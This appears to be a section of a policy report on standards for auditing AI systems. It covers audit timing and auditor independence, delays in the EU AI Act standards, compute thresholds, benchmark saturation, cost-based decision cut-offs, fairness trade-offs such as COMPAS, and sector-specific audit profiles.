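Even a good measure of drift won't reliably show which answers have become worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for answers that were right in the old version and wrong in the new one. On one set of programming problems, each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that had worked before. They tried several warning signs, including the model's confidence and how far its predictions had moved between versions. Some helped on some tasks, but none worked best for every task and every update, so an auditor who wants to know what an update broke still has to rerun the tests.

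### Periodic, triggered and continuous audits

A standard can require audits on fixed dates, after certain changes, or all the time.

| Timing | Main cost | What it misses | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | A full audit each time | Changes between audits | The auditor wants the client to hire it again |
| Triggered | Depends on how often the system changes | Changes that nobody reports or that fall below the threshold | The client may decide what counts as a trigger |
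| Continuous | Building the checks and investigating alarms | Anything the checks don't cover | The auditor depends more on the client and gets to know its staff |

If a full audit takes four people three months, an annual audit requires one person-year of work, and auditing all six versions in the earlier example would require six. Ema and colleagues suggest matching the depth and cost of an audit to the system's risk, so a company might pay to audit every version of a medical system but not every version of one that recommends films.

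Companies know when a periodic audit is coming and can prepare for it. The report may also describe something that no longer exists. Online platforms, for example, have removed features that auditors had examined.

Triggered audits focus on the changes that seem to matter, but the auditor usually has to rely on the company to report them. Customers can provide a partial check. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies building on someone else's model test each update automatically and block any that fail. This works only if the supplier lets them stay on the old version.

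Continuous auditing can catch silent updates and gradual changes in who uses a system. Automated checks may take little work to run, but people have to investigate the alarms. If an auditor runs 100 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the auditor will get about one false alarm a day. Raising the threshold for an alarm could cut this to a few a year, but the auditor would then miss more real changes. Automated checks also can't show whether managers ignored a warning from their safety team.

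Continuous auditing can also make an auditor less independent. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from other clients. A $500,000 annual audit would make up 9% of its income, while a $1.5 million contract for continuous auditing would make up 23%. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They think the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit.

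An auditor who sees every alarm may start advising the company on fixes, and then have to judge its own advice. Chiodo's worry about evaluators who share an office with the staff applies here too. Brundage and colleagues recommend limiting auditors' other work for the client and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. A standard could also have one firm run the automated checks and another do the periodic audits.

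Brundage and colleagues would combine all three approaches. Auditors would review governance periodically, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lose its status or drop to a lower grade if any of these changed materially. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. Until there is one, a standard should probably also give every certificate an expiry date, so that it lapses even if the company and its auditor decide that nothing important has changed.

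## When the standard itself goes out of date

An expiry date on a certificate protects readers when the audited system changes, but not when the standard is out of date, because the returning auditor will apply the same old criteria. A standard for AI can be out of date before anyone uses it, since committees often take longer to write one than a generation of models lasts.

### How committees make a formal standard

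ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, usually take about three years to turn a first proposal into a published standard, according to *Role of Standards* (2024) by NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 18 in that time.

The EU has its own procedure for a *harmonised standard*, which the European Commission requests in support of a law. Pouget, in *Standard Setting*, describes roughly these steps:

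1. The Commission writes a request that sets the scope, the deadline and the legal requirements the standard has to cover. It consults the standards bodies and other interested groups first, so that they will accept it.
2. National standards bodies send experts to a technical committee, which forms a working group to draft the text by consensus. If a suitable international standard exists, the group normally starts from that.
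3. In a stage called the *enquiry*, the national bodies collect comments on the draft from anyone with an interest in it.
4. The national bodies vote. Only small changes are possible after that.
5. The Commission checks the text against its request and the law. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. The national bodies adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflict with it.

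Companies may ignore the standard and work out for themselves what the law requires. But a company that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means it is up to the authorities to prove that the company has broken the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The presumption also protects companies that follow an outdated standard. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and that the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Until that happens, an auditor has little basis for an adverse conclusion on a requirement if the company has passed the cited standard's test for it, even if that test is obsolete.

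### The European standards for high-risk AI

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards by April 2025. The standards cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

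This is probably partly because the Commission asked so early. The AI Act did not appear in its final form until July 2024, so the experts spent the first 14 months working from a law that legislators could still change. They also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions too different from those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

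Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes a committee with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and heated debates about working methods and who may take part. Smith sees a tension between finishing on time and producing standards that are technically sound and broadly supported.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. National bodies can still reject a bad draft at the enquiry, but a flaw that an expert spots in an otherwise popular draft may remain in the first edition.

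The first standard to finish was EN 18286, on quality management. The table shows how long it took.

| Step | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission adopts its request | May 2023 | 0 |
| The draft goes out for enquiry | October 2025 | 29 |
| CEN and CENELEC approve the standard | June 2026 | 37 |
| CEN and CENELEC publish it | July 2026 | 38 |
| The citation in the Official Journal takes effect | October 2026 | 41 |
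| The first high-risk duties begin | December 2027 | 55 |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the last step before the standard could be used legally lasted until October 14. Drafting took most of the time, so cutting the final vote can save only a little.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 is a process standard, meaning that it sets how a company must work in areas such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An auditor can use it to check how a company manages its AI systems, but needs other criteria to judge whether a particular system is accurate enough or treats people fairly.

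Most of those criteria don't exist yet. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed the standards on risk management, bias, datasets, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development in July. In October, EN 18286 was still the only AI standard that gave a presumption of conformity.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link their start to the availability of standards and other support, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The proposal also set final start dates in case the standards never arrived.

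The link would have spared companies having to comply before they knew how. But many of the committee's experts come from industry, and their employers would have had a reason to let the drafting drag on, at least until the final dates.

Legislators dropped the link and kept fixed dates. The Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and the member states followed on June 29 (Council of the EU, 2026). The new law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. It moved their start to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The second recital of the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the delayed standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected.

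Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay can't fix. More time does help with missing standards, but perhaps not much. EN 18286 took a year from enquiry to citation. At that pace, another standard would have to go out for enquiry by December 2026 to be cited before the first high-risk duties apply, and companies would then have no time to prepare. The duties will start even if the standards are late again.

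### Who writes the criteria

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated CEN and CENELEC's work on the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

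The group had already asked the European Commission for the affiliations, but the department responsible for AI replied that it held no documents showing them. The Commission regards drafting as a private, independent activity, which it monitors but may not direct. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers on the committee. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission says it will check each finished standard before citing it.

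On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her view that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully and has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, a request her office published on November 27 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

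CEN-CENELEC describe participation in the committee as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, with small businesses, academics and campaign groups as well as large companies. This could be true even if a few companies do most of the drafting, and outsiders can't check whether they do without a list of who works for whom. A reader of an audit report therefore can't tell whether a lenient criterion reflects the experts' honest judgement or the interests of the companies that have to meet it.

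Even reading the standards can be expensive. NTIA found that buying all the ISO, IEC and engineering standards cited in its consultation on AI accountability would cost more than $1,700. It also found that outsiders could not see at least one draft standard on assessing AI while the committee was working on it.

### The 10^26 threshold

A number in a law can go out of date even if everyone applies it correctly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Both states use the same number.

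On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Whether those models fall outside the state laws depends on each law's rules for counting operations.

California counts the operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on an original model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to turn it into a new release. Neither figure reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it, so the new release is a frontier model.

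Other legislators have set different limits. California's rule doesn't mention the computation that an older model uses to write training examples for a new one, but recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts it towards a lower threshold of 10^25. The law that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some models *distilled* from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it, if the computation cost more than $5 million. New York later revised the law to bring it closer to California's.

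Most of the 2026 Claude models are outside California's definition if Jared Kaplan's figures include everything the state counts, but some may be inside it if the figures leave out earlier training that a release builds on. An auditor would have to check this in Anthropic's records rather than rely on public estimates of the computation behind Claude models, which Kaplan wrote have typically been too high.

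Under the California law, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and must then publish a safety framework if its revenue is also large enough. Anthropic would therefore still be covered even if most of its models were below the threshold. Duties tied to individual models, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model, would lapse first. The company could keep its framework and its yearly audit in Illinois while releasing highly capable models that the California law doesn't treat as frontier models.

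The threshold works less well for new companies. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, so a company that started then could build an equally capable model without becoming a frontier developer.

There are still good reasons to use a threshold like this. Two auditors with the same records and the same counting rule should reach the same total, and a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. Computation also still matters, and Jared Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. By the five tests for a criterion, the threshold remains reliable as it ages but gradually becomes less relevant. California has partly planned for this, since SB 53 requires a state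 agency to review the definition every year.

### A test that models have outgrown

A standard can name a test of what a model can do instead of measuring computation, but a test can quickly become too easy. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier *saturated*, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

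The Tier 4 test was useful for comparing leading models for 14 months. If a committee had included it in a proposal for an ISO standard when the test launched, and taken the usual three years, the standard would come out in mid-2028, almost two years after the test stopped being useful.

Tests become saturated partly because they have too few questions to distinguish between models with high scores. On a test with 50 questions, a model that gets 97% right and one that gets 99% right differ by one question on average. A tester would need about 770 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The weaker model makes three times as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal in practice, but the 50-question test would rarely reveal it.

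How much this harms a standard depends on what the test is for. Suppose a standard requires extra security for any model that scores above 50% on Tier 4. In July 2025 that would have covered no models. By late 2026 it might cover every leading model and some cheap ones, including many the committee never meant to cover. A rule that a company must use "the best-performing model" would be even harder to apply, because the top few scores would be too close to rank.

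A test that sets a minimum can still be useful when every good system passes it. For example, a standard might require a medical chatbot to answer 95% of basic questions about drug doses correctly, to keep out the bad ones. But if the questions leak into a chatbot's training data, it could pass by remembering the answers and still make mistakes with real patients.

### Whether to wait

Some people conclude that standards should wait until practice settles. Ziosi writes that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious risks if they act too late. A bad early standard can do particular harm in the EU, because a company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity. NTIA also found in 2024 that people working on AI had not agreed on basic terminology, and that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values on their own.

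Some governments have chosen to wait before writing formal standards, at least for the most capable models. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set out a plan to develop best practice first. As of that month, the European Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models and was relying on its code of practice, which is easier to revise. But European Parliament Research points out that following the code doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity.

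The case against waiting is that audits will happen anyway, and without a standard the auditee usually chooses the criteria. Several organisations warned NTIA about this. The accounting firm PwC said that readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did, or how much assurance to take from it, unless it refers to accepted standards. Open MIC, which works with investors, warned that companies could make their AI look responsible to investors without any meaningful effort. PwC sells audits and stands to gain from demand for them, but its point is supported by the Illinois Act, which relies on unwritten standards and leaves the risk thresholds to developers.

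Waiting can also make the problem harder to fix. If auditors spend several years accepting whatever tests developers prefer, those tests may become the "best practices" that the Illinois Act requires auditors to follow. A later committee would then have to persuade companies to give up methods they had already paid for. A plan to develop best practice first is therefore safer if outsiders help write it and it includes a date for deciding what should become binding.

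NTIA discusses a compromise in which a standard describes how to measure a risk but doesn't set the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Such a standard goes out of date more slowly. But a company can follow it without reducing its risks to an acceptable level, so NTIA thinks legislators or regulators have to set the limits separately.

The argument for waiting is strongest for numbers and named tests, which Tier 4 shows can become obsolete in little more than a year. It is much weaker for rules about the auditor, who needs to be independent, keep records and say how much assurance the report gives, regardless of which model is currently best. Standards bodies have moved faster on some of these rules. According to Portail Qualité, ISO and IEC published requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems in 2025, while their series on testing AI was still under development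 in July 2026.

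## Why one criterion does not fit every use

A number in a standard can be wrong from the start, because the right number depends on what people use the system for. A program that flags possible cancer in scans or possible spam in emails can raise a false alarm (a *false positive*) or miss a real case (a *false negative*). How readily it should flag a case depends on which mistake does more harm.

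### What each mistake costs

Suppose the program thinks there is a probability *q* that a case is real. If it flags the case, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. If it lets the case pass, the expected cost is *q* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the better choice when *q* is above this cut-off:

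**Cut-off = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. He pointed out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

If a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, the cut-off for ordering more tests is a 1/51 chance of cancer, or about 2%. If losing a real email is as bad as letting through ten spam messages, the cut-off for blocking a message is a 10/11 chance that it is spam, or about 91%. So a doctor should order more tests for a patient who is 97% likely to be healthy, while a spam filter should deliver a message that is 90% likely to be spam.

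Suppose a standard requires every such program to be 95% accurate. In the invented results below, each program handles 1,000 cases. Ten of the patients have cancer, and half of the emails are spam. Harm is measured in false alarms for the cancer programs and in missed spam messages for the filters.

| Program | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer program that flags nobody | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 500 |
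| Cancer program that flags readily | 1 | 60 | 93.9% | 110 |
| Strict spam filter | 10 | 20 | 97.0% | 210 |
| Lenient spam filter | 80 | 0 | 92.0% | 80 |

In both pairs, the more harmful program passes and the better one fails. Moving the pass mark wouldn't help, because the more harmful program scores higher on accuracy.

Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which amounts to assuming a cut-off of 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports a review, done with a language model, of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. A committee that takes its tests from the research literature could therefore easily choose accuracy.

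Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to rules about misses alone, such as "find at least 90% of cancers", because they could require very different cut-offs depending on the model and on how common the disease is. They recommend a measure such as *net benefit*, which counts the real cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much harm each does. In the example, the second cancer program scores 9 − 60/50 = 7.8 per 1,000 patients. The program that flags nobody scores 0, and flagging everyone scores 10 − 990/50 = −9.8.

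A standard could require net benefit in every field, but somebody would still have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual cut-off is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. In discussions, clinicians from different countries gave cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5% they would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40% up to 1.5.

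Patients also differ in how they weigh harms. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would want a biopsy once his risk of prostate cancer reached 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man could reasonably choose a different threshold.

The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. Elkan discusses a German credit dataset in which a bank loses 5 units when a borrower defaults and forgoes 1 unit of profit when it rejects a good customer, so it should reject anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6, or 17%. If the harm to a rejected customer counts as another unit, the cut-off rises to 2/7, or 29%. If a standard lets the lender decide how to count losses, the lender will probably use 17%.

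The formula works only if the program's probabilities are right. If 20% of the patients it rates at 10% risk have cancer, even the correct cut-off will lead to bad decisions. A program whose probabilities match the actual rates is *calibrated*. Calibration is also a common measure of fairness, because a risk score of 10% should mean the same thing for every group.

### When fairness measures conflict

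In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of those labelled high risk in each group went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct, so two auditors applying these different criteria to the same data could have reached opposite conclusions.

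Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two criteria are linked by arithmetic. Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group who are real cases. PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are real cases, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the program misses. The false positive rate, the share of everyone else that the program wrongly flags, is then:

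**False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Suppose a program is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags are real cases (a PPV of 80%), and it misses 20% of real cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not real cases | 500 | 800 |
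| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a program's flags are equally likely to be correct in groups A and B, and it misses the same share of real cases in each, but people who are not real cases are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The developer can make these false positive rates equal only by letting one of the other two measures differ between the groups.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, any program with the same PPV and the same miss rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. That accounts for much of the gap ProPublica found. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cut-off they preferred. But the base rates may themselves be biased, since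 the data can include only offences the authorities knew about.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem also applies to risk scores that people assign by judgement, so replacing the program with a human doesn't avoid the problem.

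Chouldechova's formula allows another exception for a program that outputs only yes or no. If the program never raises a false alarm, its false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses some real cases.

Some conflicts disappear when a standard specifies where each measure applies. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) notes earlier work showing that a risk score can be calibrated within each group while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. But a "yes" would then be less reliable for the group with the lower base rate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes another way to resolve the conflict, in which people change their behaviour in response to the rule. An auditor could confirm that this had worked only after people had responded.

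The main practical reply is that few people need exact equality between groups. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%. If both groups have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, their false positive rates are 20% and 8.6%, more than 11 points apart. If the first group's PPV and miss rate each rise by five points, to 85% and 25%, its false positive rate falls to 13.2%, and the groups differ by no more than five points on any of the three measures.

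In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many such combinations when they allowed differences of up to five points and the base rates were less than about 20 points apart. They then looked for fair selections in 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, and found them in most, but not all, of the tasks they highlight. In a task based on Ukrainian-language exams, no selection was fair between male and female students, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart (10.7% and 4.3%).

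Bell and colleagues searched for these selections using the real outcomes, which a developer doesn't have when a program makes its predictions. Their results show that fair selections often exist, but they don't show that a developer can train a program to find them.

A tolerance can also hide a large relative difference. With base rates of 30% and 20%, and again a PPV of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 5%. The program passes a test that allows a five-point difference, but people who should not be flagged are still 1.7 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. A standard therefore has to specify whether it limits the difference between two rates or their ratio.

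A more accurate program has less total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin proved that, for a calibrated score that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, a weighted total of the three kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the distribution of outcomes differs between groups. If the error halves, so does the total. A fix that leaves the error unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. Because unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in this total, an auditor should ask for every measure before and after a fix, not just the one the developer tried to improve.

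Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. As long as the two groups' data differ in some way, the system will violate some criterion that isn't on the list. This is a very strict idea of fairness, since almost any two groups of people differ in some way. But the result means an auditor can report only that a system met the listed criteria, not that it is fair.

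Somebody therefore has to choose which measures matter most. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this choice can't be made mathematically and has to come from the social context. When a program screens job applications, a false negative can end a good candidate's chances, while a false positive means an extra interview for the employer. They suggest that false positives may matter most in a criminal court because those errors keep people locked up. Not everyone agrees about courts. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive, which would put the cut-off for "high risk" somewhere from 28% down to about 6%.

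New York City's law on hiring tools takes the choice away from the auditee by prescribing one measure, the impact ratio.

### Taking a criterion to a new place

Selbst and colleagues use the term *portability trap* for the mistake of assuming that a tool designed for one social setting will work in another. They warn that this can happen even between two courts, because local concerns about fairness may differ.

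Sepsis prediction is a well-measured example. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, sells a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers calculated the cut-off score each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

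| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | AUROC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

(AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

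If a standard had set the cut-off for sepsis alerts at 37, which suits Emory, Michigan would have missed more cases. A cut-off of 14, which suits Michigan, would have given Emory's staff more false alarms to check.

A pass mark for performance would also have odd results. If a standard required at least 25% of alerts to be correct, the model would pass in Oregon and at Emory. It would fail at MetroHealth, mainly because sepsis is rare there, even though that is where it best distinguished patients with sepsis from those without. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon and the model's error rates stayed the same, about half of its alerts there would be correct.

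An auditor can correct for a difference in base rates with Elkan's formula, which adjusts a model's probabilities when nothing else has changed. For example, a 10% risk at a hospital where 5% of patients have a disease becomes a risk of about 4% at one where only 2% do. But the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, and it would have been about the same at each if they had differed only in how common sepsis was. The patients, the records or the local tuning must have differed as well.

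A vendor's own tests may not reveal these differences. For the first version of the model, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average of 0.65 in outside studies. Individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, which was close to the outside results or slightly below them. But a hospital can't choose a cut-off from the AUROC alone, even when it is accurate.

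Wong and colleagues advise each institution to test the model on its own patients. A standard could require this test and specify how to run it, but let each hospital choose the cut-off. Testing at every hospital would take a lot of work. Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### Models whose uses nobody knows yet

An auditor who examines a general-purpose language model before its release can't know who will use it or how serious their mistakes will be, whereas a hospital that buys a sepsis model at least knows what the model is for.

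Suppose someone asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. The developer has to decide how suspicious a request must be before the model refuses it. On a public website, answering a person who intends harm might be 20 times as bad as refusing someone with a good reason to ask. To minimise expected harm, the model should then refuse when the chance that the person intends harm is above 1/21, or about 5%. In a poison control centre, a refusal could delay treatment, so refusing someone with a good reason might be 20 times as bad as answering a person who intends harm. There the model should refuse only when the chance is above 20/21, or about 95%. A limit on harmful answers that suits the website could make the model useless in the poison control centre.

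The developer may not foresee some uses. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, recall that people once assumed that models that only produced text couldn't carry out projects with several stages. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT did this by linking several copies of a language model together. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-3.5 had not suggested that anyone would use it this way. Other technologies can also change what a model makes possible. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can program and poses no risk of bioterrorism today, but might pose a risk once biological design tools improve.

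The auditor can still test for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. For everything else, the auditor can list the uses tested and limit the report's conclusion to those. The organisation that deploys the model would then need its own audit, with criteria based on how mistakes would harm its users. But a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model may never commission that second audit, and its customers could easily mistake the developer's audit for one that covers the product.

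### General standards, sector standards and profiles

A committee could write one general standard for every use. ISAE 3000 works this way for assurance as a whole, and its rules on independence, evidence and records suit a spam filter as well as a cancer test. With a general standard, a company that sells the same software to banks and hospitals wouldn't need a different kind of audit for each, and readers could compare the reports. The standard would also cover systems that no sector regulator supervises.

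Manheim and colleagues argue that the current spread of inconsistent standards is harmful. They want a permanent board to develop audit standards and keep them up to date. But they also say that different types of model and different applications need different standards, so the board would have to write several standards rather than apply one criterion to every use.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) keeps the procedure general and derives the criteria separately from each law. The auditor first learns how the system works, then checks evidence from the auditee against the criteria, and publishes at least part of the result. The paper shows how to derive criteria from New York City's hiring law. Many of the researchers work for BABL AI, a company that has done audits under that law, so they know the practical problems but also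 have a commercial interest in this kind of audit.

A general standard can't include the numbers that matter most. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is flexible enough for many uses, but Nonnecke (2024) notes in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that this flexibility leaves the people who apply it unsure what best practice is. NIST has also identified more than 50 types of bias, so an auditor who reports that a system "passed a bias audit" tells readers very little unless the report names the types tested.

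Sector standards can be more specific because the people who write them know what harm mistakes do in their field. Clinicians can debate whether the cut-off for ovarian surgery should be 5% or 40%, but a committee that also covers spam filters can't do this well. A sector regulator may also have the power to demand evidence. The FDA reviews a medical device for a stated purpose, so it can judge whether the error rates are acceptable for that purpose. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, found in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that algorithm audits lacked specific rules and standards except in highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation.

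That finding supports sector standards, but it also shows how much they leave uncovered. A hospital's program for ranking job applicants isn't a medical device, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to any one sector. Other systems fall under several regulators at once. A UK bank that uses an algorithm to approve mortgages has to satisfy both the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial services, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in every sector. If each regulator wrote its own complete audit standard, the bank might have to produce the same evidence in two forms.

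A common core with sector *profiles* is meant to avoid both problems. The core contains the rules that apply everywhere, and each profile adds what one field needs. NIST is developing its framework this way. NTIA reported in 2024 that the US Department of Labor's disability employment office was helping to write a profile on inclusive hiring, to guide employers who use AI in recruitment. To serve as audit criteria, a profile like this would need more precise requirements, such as those in the invented example below.

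| Subject | Common core | Profile for ovarian surgery | Profile for spam filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of mistakes | Record the cut-off and who chose it | Use a cut-off between 5% and 40% | Use a cut-off of at least 90% |
| Fairness | Report error rates and PPV for each group | Compare miss rates across age groups | Compare false alarms across languages |
| Place of testing | Test where people will use the system | Test at each hospital | Test on each customer's recent mail |

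The core could stay the same for years while specialists revised the profiles. An auditor trained on the core would need to learn only the new parts when moving to another field.

The approach depends on somebody writing the profiles, and there could be a great many. Europe's experience with its AI standards suggests that the more specific ones take longest, since the standard on quality management was ready before those on bias and risk. Until a field has its profile, an auditor has only the core, and a company could present the result as a full audit. The core should therefore require the report to state that no profile existed and who chose the criteria instead. Some systems would also fit more than one profile, so the core needs a rule for deciding which applies.

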